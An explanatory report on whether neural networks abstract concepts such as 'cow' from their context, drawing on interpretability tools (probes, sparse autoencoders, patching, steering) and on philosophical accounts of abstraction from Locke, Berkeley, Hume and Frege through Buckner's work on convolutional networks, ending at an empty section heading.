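# Do neural networks abstract concepts from their context? The evidence from representations and what counts as abstraction

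## What the question asks and how a network represents things

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes those numbers on examples until the program's outputs come close to the desired ones. A network that sorts photographs, for example, learns from many pictures labelled "cow", most of them with grass in them, rather than from a written rule for what a cow is. It ends up with some internal arrangement that yields the right label for new pictures. Researchers in computer vision, neuroscience and language modelling have asked whether such an arrangement responds to the cow alone or to the cow together with the grass, and they usually call this the question of abstraction.

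A photograph of a cow on a pasture and one of a cow on a beach differ in nearly every pixel. If a network has something like a concept of a cow that applies wherever the cow stands, then something inside the network should be the same for both pictures, but it is hard to say what. In some networks even the final answer changes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks that misclassify cows in unexpected places such as a beach, and that may label a lush hillside with no animal on it as a herd of grazing sheep. Grass is a good sign of cows as long as the two appear together in the training pictures. Other networks handle unfamiliar backgrounds better. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), researchers pasted seals into fifteen foreign environments, including offices and cityscapes, and their detector missed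 the seal in only 42 of 660 composites, though it also began to label some clouds and studio items as seals.

A good network need not ignore an object's surroundings, because they can help as well as mislead. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2024) describes a dog that a viewer can identify only from the owners standing next to it, and a cheetah photographed after a snowfall in South Africa, where the snow wrongly suggests a snow leopard. So the demand for sameness can sensibly apply only to whatever part of the network's activity stands for *cow*.

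### Object and background, type and instance

Context here means whatever varies while the object or concept stays the same. This includes two different kinds of variation, which discussions of abstraction often don't distinguish.

An object's background is the part of its context that surrounds it in a scene, and the two can mostly be separated by editing the image. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), Bersch, Tran and Roig cut objects out of photographs and filled the holes with image-editing software, which gave them 1,137 scenes without their objects and a library of objects without scenes. Image classifiers shown only the objects, on black, white or noise backgrounds, were roughly 12 to 16 percentage points less accurate than on the original photographs. Shown only the empty scenes, six representative models still predicted the missing object's label 13.3% of the time on average, compared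 with about 0.1% for random guessing among a thousand labels. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) varied the background without editing the images, by using pictures from twenty camera traps that monitor wild animals. Each camera stays in one place, so the background hardly changes between its pictures but differs from one camera to another.

An instance is one particular case of a concept, with its own size, colour, pose or wording, and the type is what the instances have in common. An instance of a cow might be a Jersey lying down, seen from behind in evening light. Removing the background does not separate the type from the instance, because a cut-out Jersey on a white page is still a Jersey lying down. John Locke's account of general ideas is about separating type from instance, not about removing backgrounds. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, describe this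 task as grouping. To tell dogs from cats, a system may gather its responses to dogs of every breed, size and viewing angle into one region, and its responses to cats into another.

A network could manage either separation without the other. It might recognise cows on any beach but only when they stand upright in profile, or recognise every breed in every pose but only on grass. *Humans and deep networks largely agree on which kinds of variation make object recognition harder* (2016) reports an experiment in which people sorted briefly shown pictures into cars and animals, while the objects and backgrounds were varied independently. On a uniform background, people were right about 95% of the time even when the objects varied a great deal. Natural backgrounds lowered their accuracy sharply, mostly when the objects also varied a lot, so in people at least the two difficulties are distinct but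 make each other worse.

In language, the context that varies includes the wording, the language and the format of the question. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) presents each of seven relations between words, such as antonym and cause-to-effect, as open-ended examples in English, as open-ended examples in French or Spanish, and as multiple-choice questions. The relation between *hot* and *cold* is the same in all of them. Format and language correspond roughly to the background in an image, and the choice of word pair (*hot* and *cold*, *big* and *small*) corresponds to the instance. Separate components of one model can also carry wording and meaning. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) builds on a distinction between attention heads, the components that move information from one position in a text to another, that copy an earlier word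 exactly and those that copy only its approximate meaning.

In this report, abstraction means a process, or the format of the representation it produces, and it applies to cows as much as to justice. If a model represented justice in a way that worked only for English legal prose, and cows in a way that worked for any picture, its representation of cows would be the more abstract one. "Abstract" is also commonly used for subject matter such as justice. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *What are They Thinking?*, which examines how language models represent ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They call these high-level abstract concepts because the words cover a broad range of things.

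### Activations, layers and features

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to its trained weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for an input is called the input's *activation vector*, or representation, at that layer. In Llama-3-8B, one of the language models that Abdelwahab and colleagues studied, the vector for each word or word-piece has 4,096 numbers. One can treat these as the coordinates of a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where inputs with similar vectors lie close together.

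Which representations lie close together depends on the layer. Near the input, the cow on grass may lie close to an empty pasture, since both pictures are mostly green. In later layers, the cow on grass should lie closer to the cow on the beach if the network has learned anything general about cows. In transformers, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to a running vector instead of overwriting it (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*). Details of the context might therefore survive into late layers even when they aren't needed for the task.

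A *feature* is something in the network whose activity tracks a property one can describe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews a good deal of evidence that single neurons, each of which is one number in the list, tend to respond to several kinds of thing at once. Researchers therefore look for features among directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. Suppose one neuron responds to cows and car doors, and another only to car doors. Neither is a cow feature, but subtracting the second neuron's activity from the first's gives something close to one.

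The simplest way to find a *concept direction* is to take the average activation vector of inputs with the concept and subtract the average of inputs without it. For example, subtracting the average for five hundred photographs of horses from the average for five hundred photographs of cows gives a direction from horse towards cow. One can compute this direction separately from beach photographs and from pasture photographs, then compare the two. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, make this kind of comparison with red and blue squares and circles. Their abstraction score measures how closely the direction between square and circle computed from red shapes matches the one computed from blue shapes.

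A *linear probe* is a small classifier trained on activation vectors. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the sum passes a threshold. Sawant and Krejčí compare probes to thermometers in the hidden layers because they measure the network without changing it. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether short texts involved ambition. The probe was given the vector for each text's last word-piece in Llama-3-8B. It was right about half the time on vectors entering the network and 91% of the time on vectors at layer 15.

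With a probe, the researcher has to choose the concept beforehand. Sharkey and colleagues contrast that approach with taking the network apart first and asking afterwards what the parts do, and the usual tool for the latter is the *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network, which learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the notation of *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), lightly simplified,

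*ĥ* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

where *ĥ* is the reconstruction of the original vector *h*, *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction in the dictionary, and each *z* is the amount of that direction in the input. Training favours a close reconstruction with nearly all the *z* values at zero. For the cow on the beach, the sum might contain four parts of an entry that responds to cattle and two parts of one that responds to sand, with thousands of other entries unused. The name "cattle" comes from a researcher who has looked at the pictures that activate the entry, and the researcher may be wrong.

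None of these methods shows that the network uses what they find. Sawant and Krejčí make this point about probes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, extends it to sparse autoencoders, treating their features as candidates until someone has tested them causally. In such a test, called an intervention, researchers change the internal representation and observe the output.

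*Patching* copies activity from one run of the network into another. Opiełka and colleagues gave a model the pairs *hot–cold* and *big–small* followed by *clean*, for which the correct answer is *dirty*. They then made a corrupted prompt by replacing *hot* with *house* and *big* with *eagle*, so that the pairs no longer shared a relation. They averaged one attention head's activity over intact prompts, inserted that average into the run on the corrupted prompt, and measured the head's contribution by how much the probability of *dirty* rose.

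*Steering* adds a chosen direction *v* to the activation vector, *h* ← *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength, and it needs no second run. Opiełka and colleagues mixed antonym pairs with English–French translation pairs in a single prompt that ended with *salty*. Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and *sweet* a probability of 2%. Adding a vector they had extracted from English antonym prompts raised the probability of *sweet* by up to 56 percentage points.

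### Three views and what divides them

One view is that networks filter context out. Details such as pasture, pose and phrasing drop away from layer to layer, leaving an *invariant* representation, one that stays the same when the context changes. A second view is that networks mix context in, so their representation of a cow depends on where the cow is standing. Such a representation is *entangled*. A third view is that networks represent a cow and the beach it is standing on in *separable* form, so that one can read or change either without the other.

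A toy case with invented numbers makes the difference easier to see. Let each picture produce an activation vector of only two numbers.

| Picture | Context filtered out | Context mixed in | Both kept, separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | (5, 0) | (5, 2) | (5, 2) |
| Horse on grass | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Cow on beach | (5, 0) | (3, 1) | (5, −2) |
| Horse on beach | (1, 0) | (3, 5) | (1, −2) |
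| Cow minus horse, on grass | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Cow minus horse, on beach | (4, 0) | (0, −4) | (4, 0) |

A probe trained on the grass pictures would learn to use the first number. In the mixed case it fails on the beach, where the first number is 3 for both animals. In the other two cases it works everywhere, and the concept direction is the same on grass and on sand. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the network has discarded the background. Testing that requires trying to read the background as well. Chung and Abbott, summarising work on brains and trained networks, favour the separable view and stress that this kind of abstraction does not simply discard the other variables. Opiełka and colleagues, by contrast, define abstraction as including the discarding of surface details. One view may not fit every case. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference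 in large language models* (2026) reports an entangled arrangement in sessions without inference and a more separable one in sessions with it.

Researchers who agree that a representation persists across contexts can still disagree about its importance, first over whether it drives the network's behaviour. A network could have a context-independent representation of cows and still base its answers on the grass around them. Patching and steering can test this directly, but probes provide almost no evidence about it.

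A probe has trained weights of its own, so the representation it finds may belong more to the probe than to the network. Abdelwahab and colleagues checked for this by scrambling the labels or the inputs during training. Accuracy fell to about 50%, so the probe was not finding ambition in noise. But when they averaged the vectors of all the words in a text before any layer had processed them, a probe still reached 87%. For short texts, much of the signal is already in the vocabulary, so a high score does not show that the network's layers computed the concept. The researchers conclude that whether the probe or the network holds the concept is a matter of degree.

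The third dispute is whether such a representation, if it exists and the network uses it, is a concept. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) treats the relation between human concepts and the features that sparse autoencoders find as an open question. A direction that separates cows from horses in every available photograph might only be a reliable detector of a certain outline and hide. Determining what else a concept of a cow would require takes an account of what concepts are, as well as more photographs.

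## What philosophers have meant by abstraction

Most philosophical accounts of abstraction aim to explain how a mind that encounters only particular things comes to have ideas that apply to many of them. *Empiricism without Magic* (Buckner, 2018) sorts the main accounts into families, in which a thinker leaves out what distinguishes the particulars, takes one particular to stand for the rest, or looks for what stays the same when the particulars are transformed. Each suggests something different to look for inside a trained network.

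### Leaving out what differs

John Locke gave the classic statement of abstraction as subtraction in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690). He argues that although everything that exists is particular, words can be general because they stand for general ideas. In his account, a child starts with ideas of its nurse and its mother, which are like pictures of those two people. Later it notices that many other things resemble them in shape and other qualities. It then forms the idea of *man* by leaving out of its ideas of Peter, James, Mary and Jane whatever is peculiar to each, and keeping what they have in common. Locke insists that the child adds nothing new.

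The child can repeat the operation. If it leaves out the human shape and some other properties, what remains is a body with life, sense and spontaneous motion, which is the idea of *animal*. Leaving out sense and motion gives the idea of a living thing, and the same procedure leads eventually to *being* and *thing*. For Locke, every more general idea is a part of the less general ideas under it. If we write an idea as a set of simpler ideas, the general idea is the overlap between the particular ones:

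*man* = *Peter* ∩ *James* ∩ *Mary* ∩ *Jane*

The idea of *animal* is then a smaller set inside *man*, and it applies to more things because it contains less.

Interpreters disagree about what happens to the features that abstraction leaves out. *Abstraction and the Origin of General Ideas* (Laurence and Margolis, 2012) describes two readings. On the first, someone who gets the idea of whiteness from milk, chalk and snow keeps the whole idea of the milk and attends only to its colour. On the second, they build a new idea that lacks the milk's other features. If abstraction means building a new idea, a network's abstract representation of a cow should contain no trace of the grass around it. If it means selective attention, the grass can stay in the representation as long as the network doesn't use it when it needs only the cow.

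Locke argues that children know particular truths long before they know general maxims, and he remarks that general ideas take "pains and skill" to form. His example is the general idea of a triangle, which must be neither oblique nor right-angled, and neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once". He says this idea is imperfect and cannot exist, but that the mind needs such ideas to communicate and to enlarge its knowledge.

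Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be "all and none" of the different kinds of triangle at once. "None" is what one would expect if abstraction subtracts the features on which triangles differ. "All" is puzzling, because nothing can be both equilateral and scalene. Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, finds it unclear why Locke included "all", since an idea containing only what triangles share would apply to both kinds without containing the distinguishing features of either.

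Dropping the word "all" doesn't remove the difficulty, though. Subtraction suits things with detachable parts, and the length of a side is not a detachable part of the side. The same is true of a person's height. If the idea of Peter contains *tall* and the idea of James contains *short*, the overlap contains neither, so the idea of *man* includes no height, although every man has one. Locke needs an idea of having some unspecified height, and it is hard to see how leaving things out could produce that by itself.

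Networks have a version of this problem. A layer's activation vector has a fixed number of entries, and each entry always has a value, even if that value is zero, so nothing can be missing from the vector. A network can leave out size only in the sense that the vector stays the same when the size changes.

### Letting one particular stand for the rest

Twenty years after Locke, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), George Berkeley reported that he could not form the abstract ideas Locke described. He could imagine a man with two heads, the upper half of a man on the body of a horse, or a hand or an eye apart from the rest of the body. But any hand he imagined had some particular shape and colour, and any man he imagined was tall, short or middle-sized. He concluded that he could separate parts or qualities in thought only if they could exist apart.

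Berkeley's distinction is similar to the one between background and instance. He allows the kind of separation involved in cutting a cow out of a photograph, since a cow can exist without the pasture. But he would deny that anyone can picture a cow with no size, colour or posture, since no cow exists without these.

Berkeley replaces Locke's general ideas with particular ideas that stand for all others of the same kind. A geometer who wants to show how to cut a line in half draws a black line an inch long. The line is general only because it stands for all lines, so whatever the geometer proves of it holds for every line. Berkeley argues that such a proof need not depend on the peculiarities of the figure used. A geometer might use a right-angled isosceles triangle to prove that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but the proof never mentions the right angle or the equal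 sides, so it applies equally to triangles that lack these features. In a passage he added in a later edition, Berkeley grants that a person can consider a figure merely as triangular, without attending to its particular angles and sides.

That concession brings Berkeley close to the reading of Locke in which abstraction is selective attention. They still disagree about whether the mind also contains a separate idea that corresponds to the general word. Berkeley thinks language misleads people into believing it does. A definition of "triangle" fixes how to use the word, but a person can follow the definition and have a different idea in mind each time. Similarly, an image classifier might answer "cow" for every cow and nothing else, even if it has no internal state, other than the answer itself, that all cows produce. So correct labels are not enough to show that a network has an abstract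 representation.

Berkeley's case against Locke is weaker than his own proposal. As Laurence and Margolis point out, it assumes that ideas are mental images that represent things by resembling them, and a present-day defender of abstraction can reject that assumption. Nobody can draw a triangle of no particular shape, but this has no bearing on whether an activation vector could represent triangles in general, because the vector is not a picture. Laurence and Margolis also distrust both philosophers' reliance on introspection. Locke found abstract ideas in his mind and Berkeley found none in his, but psychologists have since learned that introspection can't reach much of the mind.

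David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), adopted Berkeley's proposal and added a psychological mechanism. He starts from a dilemma, which Mattey sets out. An idea of *man* that covers men of every size must represent either all the sizes or none of them. Philosophers had settled on none, because representing all of them seemed to require an infinite mind. Hume argues that the idea cannot leave size out. We cannot distinguish a line's precise length from the line itself, so we cannot separate the two in thought. He adds that ideas copy sense impressions, which always have precise degrees.

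Hume therefore defends a weaker version of "all". After people have applied the same word to many things that resemble each other, hearing the word brings one of those things to mind, along with a habit of calling up the others, which are present "only in power" until they are needed.

This readiness helps correct mistakes. Someone who has an equilateral triangle in mind might conclude that the three angles of any triangle are equal, but scalene and isosceles triangles will then come to mind and show that this is false. It also lets one image serve several concepts. In an example that Mattey explains, the same inch-high equilateral triangle can come to mind with the words "figure", "rectilinear figure", "regular figure", "triangle" and "equilateral triangle". The words differ in which other figures they make the person ready to recall, so no one could tell from the image alone which of the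 five concepts the person was using. If concepts in networks work this way, a single activation vector won't be enough to identify a concept either, and one would need to know how the rest of the network uses the vector.

Hume's reply is weakest in explaining how the habit selects the right particulars. The word "triangle" calls up things that the person has heard called triangles, but a general idea should also apply to triangles that nobody has named yet, which have no association with the word. A new triangle can only qualify by resembling the old ones in the right respect. A red triangle, for example, resembles a blue triangle in shape and a red square in colour.

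Buckner raises this problem and also asks how thinkers could know that their examples were varied enough to stand for the whole class. His example is Euclidean geometry, whose principles people took to be necessary truths for centuries, until nineteenth-century mathematicians described consistent alternatives. Hume admits that the habit sometimes fails, especially with complicated ideas. But he doesn't explain how it selects, because he thinks that nobody can explain the ultimate causes of what the mind does. According to Mattey, he instead offers analogies, such as that a person can calculate with the number one thousand without picturing a thousand things, and that one word can bring back a whole memorised poem. These analogies make it plausible that people have such habits, but they don't explain why the habit attached to "triangle" should follow shape and not colour.

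Suppose a program stores a thousand labelled photographs and gives each new photograph the label of the most similar stored one. If it measures similarity pixel by pixel, a cow on a beach may match a horse on a beach and get the wrong label. If it compares the animals' shapes and ignores the sand, it will do better, but then the abstraction is already built into the measure of similarity. Hume comes closest to this point in his appendix. Mattey reports that Hume observes there that blue is more like green than like red, although simple colours have no parts to share. So resemblance might be basic and need no common ingredient. But Laurence and Margolis object that Hume never asks how the mind registers a resemblance.

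### Staying the same under transformation

A different approach is common for mathematical and logical properties. Buckner describes it as applying a set of changes and seeing which properties stay the same. For example, moving, rotating or enlarging a triangle doesn't change its angles, and the number of things in a collection doesn't depend on the order in which one counts them.

The logician Gottlob Frege gave a famous example of this kind in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884). The direction of line *a* is the same as the direction of line *b* if and only if *a* and *b* are parallel:

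dir(*a*) = dir(*b*) ⟺ *a* ∥ *b*

Nobody has to picture a direction without a line here, or choose one line to stand for the others. It is enough to say when two lines have the same direction. The "if" half means that shifting a line sideways or lengthening it makes no difference to its direction. The "only if" half means that lines at an angle to each other have different directions. The definition works because parallelism sorts all lines into classes that don't overlap, so there is exactly one direction for each class. (For this purpose a line counts as parallel to itself.)

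The same form gives a strict definition of abstraction for any representation. Let each input consist of an object *o* in a context *c*, and let *r*(*o*, *c*) be the representation it produces. Then put "is the same object" in place of "is parallel":

*r*(*o*₁, *c*₁) = *r*(*o*₂, *c*₂) ⟺ *o*₁ = *o*₂

If every object can appear in every context, this amounts to two conditions:

- *r*(*o*, *c*) = *r*(*o*, *c*′) for every object and every pair of contexts;
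- *r*(*o*, *c*) ≠ *r*(*o*′, *c*) whenever *o* and *o*′ are different objects.

Invariance alone is not enough, since a network that produced a row of zeros for every picture would be perfectly invariant. In the toy table of cows and horses on grass and sand, the vectors with the context filtered out meet both conditions. The separable vectors fail because their second entry changes with the surface, but their first entry meets both conditions on its own. So part of a representation can meet the definition even when the whole does not.

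So it matters what counts as a part. If the result of any computation on the vector counts, then the raw pixels also meet the definition, as long as some computation could sort them into cows and horses. The definition would then not distinguish a network that had learned about cows from one that hadn't.

Whether a representation is abstract also depends on what counts as the object. If *o* is an individual animal, its breed belongs to the object. If *o* is the kind *cow*, breed is part of the context, along with pose and lighting. Each of Locke's steps, from *man* to *animal* to *living thing*, moves more properties out of the object and into the context. A representation of *animal* that strictly met the definition could not distinguish a cow from a horse. So it makes little sense to call a representation abstract without saying which differences it should leave out.

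For everyday categories the strict definition asks too much. Buckner follows psychologists who hold that categories such as *chair* have graded membership and no single feature that every member shares. He settles for less than exact sameness. A cat seen from the front should come out closer to a cat seen from behind than to a dog seen from the front. With *d* for the distance between two representations, the requirement is roughly

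*d*(*r*(*o*, *c*), *r*(*o*, *c*′)) < *d*(*r*(*o*, *c*), *r*(*o*′, *c*))

and he argues that image networks meet it by a process he calls transformational abstraction. Exact equality would be an unreasonable demand on a network in any case, because a change to a few pixels will usually shift the numbers in later layers a little.

### Whether a learner must already have the idea

To use Frege's equivalence, one must already be able to recognise parallel lines. This is harmless in a definition but a serious problem in an account of learning, because a learner who can already tell which things are the same in the relevant way seems to have the general idea that the account was meant to explain.

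Edmund Husserl raised this objection against Locke and his successors in his *Logical Investigations* (1900–1901). He argued that things are alike only in some respect, and that this respect is the universal in question. In *Mental Acts* (1957), Peter Geach attacked the related doctrine that people get their concepts by picking out one feature of experience and ignoring the others.

Laurence and Margolis illustrate the objection with a child who sees some snowballs and acquires the idea of white. They ask how the child could represent a snowball before acquiring that idea. If the child represents the snowball as cold, round, solid and white, the child already has the idea of white. If the child has only a bare pointer to each snowball, a *this* and a *that*, the child has no reason to group them. Even if the child did group three snowballs, the group would not extend to a fourth white thing,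 and nothing would mark whiteness, rather than roundness, as what the three had in common.

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that the whiteness of one sheet of paper cannot be the whiteness of another. Philosophers now call a property that belongs to only one thing a trope. A child who started from tropes would represent one snowball's whiteness and another's, and would then have to notice that they are similar to form the general idea of white. A general idea of similarity would already be a general idea, and it would help little because any two things are similar in endlessly many ways. An idea of similarity *in whiteness* is just the idea of white again. The child might instead represent the particular similarity between these two whitenesses. But a third white thing adds two more particular similarities, and the child then needs further ones to see that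 all three are alike, and so on without end.

The remaining possibility is a single representation that means "cold, round and white" all at once, without having parts. Laurence and Margolis object that a hundred features can combine in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways, and each combination would need a separate representation. The child would also have no way to pick out the whiteness. Berkeley's account has the same problem, because attending to the colour of an image requires some way of representing the colour.

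E. J. Lowe had earlier made a similar objection about objects. He argued that to single out an animal in a scene, one must at least represent it as an animal. Laurence and Margolis disagree, citing evidence that even young children can track an object by its position and movement without classifying it. If they are right, separating an object from its background may take much less prior knowledge than recognising its type.

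Laurence and Margolis present their argument as an inference to the best explanation, not as a proof. They allow that some purely causal process might turn contact with white things into an idea of white without any representations as input, though they find such a process mysterious. A trained network is not an example of this, even though its training is a causal process that we can write down, because it starts from pixel values and not from bare contact with snow. The value for a certain brightness at a certain position is the same in every picture with that brightness there, so in this thin sense the input is general before training begins. Training shows how a system can get from very narrow generality to broader generality, which Laurence and Margolis think people do too.

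### Starting from a stock of general features

Laurence and Margolis adapt their account of abstraction from W. V. O. Quine's essay "Natural Kinds" (1969). Quine supposed that learners can discriminate fine-grained properties such as shades of colour, have an innate standard of similarity, and change their behaviour in response to rewards and corrections. A learner rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Quine described these abilities as dispositions to behave. Laurence and Margolis object that this description only restates what needs explaining, and they appeal to representations and computations instead. They define abstraction as a computation that isolates a region of a *quality space*, which is a set of fine-grained general representations arranged by similarity.

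To acquire the idea of white, a learner represents the exact shades of snow, paper and milk, and gets feedback on which shades count as white. If *P* is the set of shades with positive feedback and *N* the set with negative feedback, the learner needs a region *W* such that

*P* ⊆ *W* and *W* ∩ *N* = ∅

Many regions satisfy this, including one that contains only the shades the learner has already seen. The arrangement of the space has to narrow the choice, for instance by making the learner prefer a simple, connected region that includes the unseen shades between the familiar ones.

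The result could be a long list of shades ("this one or that one or …") or a new, unstructured representation that any shade in the region activates. Laurence and Margolis lean towards the second, partly because later processing would not have to carry every shade along. Locke's phrase about the triangle then has a harmless reading, since the region contains all the kinds of triangle and the representation they activate specifies none of them. Buckner similarly defends the triangle passage as an attempt to describe a region rather than an image. A system can drop the exact shade or shape from the general representation and still keep it in the fine-grained ones.

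This process does not require language. Locke denied that animals could abstract because he saw no evidence that they used general signs. Laurence and Margolis cite experiments in which Richard Herrnstein and his colleagues trained pigeons to pick out pictures of trees. The birds had to respond to the top corner of a tree in the background of a scene and reject a leafy stalk of celery in the foreground. Other researchers trained pigeons on pictures of cars and chairs, of which the birds almost certainly had no innate ideas. The experiments show that pigeons can generalise, but not which of these accounts describes how, because they record only which pictures the birds respond to.

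Accepting this answer means conceding something to nativism, the view that minds come equipped with many specialised systems for learning about particular subjects. Laurence and Margolis give up Locke's hope of explaining every general idea by abstraction, and conclude that some general representations are innate. The concession can be small, since it doesn't require an innate idea of a cow, or even of white. They also argue that abstraction itself is neutral between nativists and empiricists, who prefer a few general-purpose learning systems.

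Studies of colour give mixed evidence on whether language creates the boundaries between colours. Speakers of Berinmo, in Papua New Guinea, have five basic colour terms, one of which covers yellow and many shades that English speakers call green. This suggests that language divides up a colour space that people share. But four-month-old infants who had grown used to a blue light of 480 nanometres looked longer at a green light of 510 than at a blue light of 450, though both were 30 nanometres away from the first. The space may therefore have boundaries before a child learns any words.

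A network's closest equivalent to an innate stock is the format of its input, its layout of connections, its learning rule, and whatever similarities these create before training. Raw pixels are a poor choice of quality space for recognising cows. But Laurence and Margolis allow that the fine-grained representations may be learned and that the space may change, so a network could in principle build up its stock in stages, with each layer supplying features for the next. The circularity objection therefore does not rule out abstraction in networks, but it does raise the question of where a network's similarities come from. In a network trained on labelled photographs, they come partly from the people who wrote the labels. Those people have already judged which pictures belong together, and the network has to extend their judgement to pictures they never saw.

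The accounts make different demands on a trained network, and one network could meet some of them and fail others.

| Account | What a learned system would need | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | Deletion of detail: the representation of a cow contains nothing about its pose, size or surroundings | A probe can still read those details from the representation |
| Representative particular | General use of stored particulars: whole examples, plus a way of finding the relevant ones | The system matches new inputs to its examples by irrelevant details, such as the sand |
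| Invariance | A representation, or a definite part of one, that is the same in every context and different for different objects | The representation of the cow changes with the context, or the cow and the horse get the same one |
| Region of a quality space | A prior stock of general features and a measure of similarity, from which training isolates a region | The available features do not distinguish the objects, so no amount of feedback could isolate the region |

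## The case that networks do abstract

If abstraction starts from narrow features, a network needs a process that turns them into more general ones. Buckner argues that image networks have such a process and that one can follow it operation by operation. Other researchers have found neurons and features in trained networks that respond to the same thing in a photograph, a drawing and a sentence. That evidence doesn't depend on any one network design, so it also applies to language models.

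### Tolerance for nuisance variation

Buckner starts from a complaint by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote in 1991 that no program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary images. Chairs are hard for a program to find because a chair seen from the front has little in common, pixel by pixel, with the same chair seen from above. Brooks thought researchers avoided the problem by doing the abstraction themselves, which left their programs little to do except search.

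Computer-vision researchers call the properties that cause this difficulty *nuisance variables*. They include size, position and rotation in pictures, and pitch, tone and duration in sound. The same few variables make chairs, tables and cats hard to recognize, so a system that has learned to adjust for them in one category can often reuse the adjustment in another.

Buckner describes the task as rearranging a space in which each category occupies a region, or *manifold*. In the space of raw pixels, the regions for different categories are tangled together, like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, a comparison he borrows. A network has to apply a series of transformations that flatten the sheets until a straight cut can separate them. A linear probe makes this kind of cut, so his account predicts that probes will succeed at later layers and fail at earlier ones.

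He then defines one format as more abstract than another, relative to a range of classification tasks, if it is more tolerant of the nuisance variation that a system must overcome to succeed at those tasks. What counts as a nuisance depends on the task. Rotation is a nuisance when looking for chairs, but not when sorting handwritten digits, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9.

### Filter, threshold and maximum

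Buckner's argument concerns *deep convolutional networks*, which dominated image recognition when he wrote. They repeat three operations from layer to layer.

The first operation applies a *filter*, a small set of weights. The network multiplies each weight by the pixel value it covers and adds up the results, then repeats this across the image with the same weights. For example, a filter with the weights −1 and +1 subtracts each pixel's brightness from that of the pixel to its right, so its output is high where the picture goes from dark to light, from left to right.

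| Picture | Brightness | Filter output | After the threshold | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark to light, in the middle | 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9 | (0, 0.9, 0) | (0, 0.9, 0) | 0.9 |
| Dark to light, further left | 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | (0.9, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0) | 0.9 |
| Light to dark, in the middle | 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0 | (0, −0.9, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The network then applies a threshold. In the simplest version, it replaces every negative number with zero, so only positions where the filter found its feature pass on a signal. In the third picture, the edge runs the wrong way for this filter, so the threshold removes the response.

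The last operation, *max-pooling*, takes the largest value among neighbouring positions. The first two pictures show the same edge one pixel apart, and the filter's outputs for them are (0, 0.9, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0). The maximum is 0.9 for both, and still 0 for the third picture. Pooling has therefore removed the difference in position between the first two pictures while still separating them from the third, which differs in kind. In this small example, the result meets both conditions of the strict definition of abstraction modelled on Frege.

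The filter alone would not have done this. When the edge moves one step, the filter's output moves one step with it, a property that mathematicians call *equivariance*. If *T* stands for shifting the picture, *f* for the filter and threshold, and *p* for pooling, then

*f*(*Tx*) = *T f*(*x*), but *p*(*f*(*Tx*)) = *p*(*f*(*x*))

as long as the edge stays within the group of positions that the pooling step covers. The filter makes the response to an edge the same wherever the edge appears, and pooling then discards where the response occurred.

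Other ways of combining the positions would also work. The Neocognitron, which Kunihiko Fukushima designed in 1979 after studies of the visual cortex of cats, used averages instead of maxima. Both outputs in the example average 0.3. But an average shrinks as the group of positions grows, so one edge among nine positions would give an average of only 0.1, while the maximum would still be 0.9.

A single round of pooling tolerates only small shifts, because an edge that moves far enough falls into the next group. More rounds extend the range. If every group covers three positions of the layer below, a second round covers about nine of the original positions and a third about 27. The filters in later layers work on pooled outputs, so a filter for corners can combine two lines even if neither line is in an exact place.

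Buckner's survey *Deep Learning* extends the idea from position to orientation. A pooling unit that takes input from a filter for vertical lines and one for horizontal lines passes on the stronger response, so it signals a line of either kind. Most convolutional networks, however, pool each filter's outputs separately, so their tolerance for rotation has to come from weights that later layers learn. The example doesn't explain how they learn them.

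Buckner argues that convolutional networks can do this with resources that a real system could have. He doesn't claim that only deep networks could do it, since a three-layer network with unlimited neurons can approximate any continuous function. Convolution saves computation because a filter with *k* weights needs about *k* × *n* multiplications to produce *n* outputs, whereas a layer that connects all *m* inputs to all *n* outputs needs *m* × *n*, and *m* is often orders of magnitude larger than *k*. He cites a textbook calculation in which a convolutional network detects edges roughly 60,000 times more efficiently than a traditional three-layer one.

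Buckner argues that the process works on Brooks's own example, chairs. In a 2012 collection of 11,530 photographs, chairs were the hardest of twenty kinds of object to recognise, yet several convolutional networks labelled them correctly 50 to 70% of the time. He also cites AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. With its search procedure switched off, AlphaGo chose moves using only its convolutional networks and still won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated more than 100,000 games for every move. AlphaGo received the board as symbols, not as a picture. Since patterns of stones mostly keep their strategic meaning when the board is rotated or reflected, Buckner concludes that the same kind of abstraction can work outside perception.

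### What the mechanism leaves out

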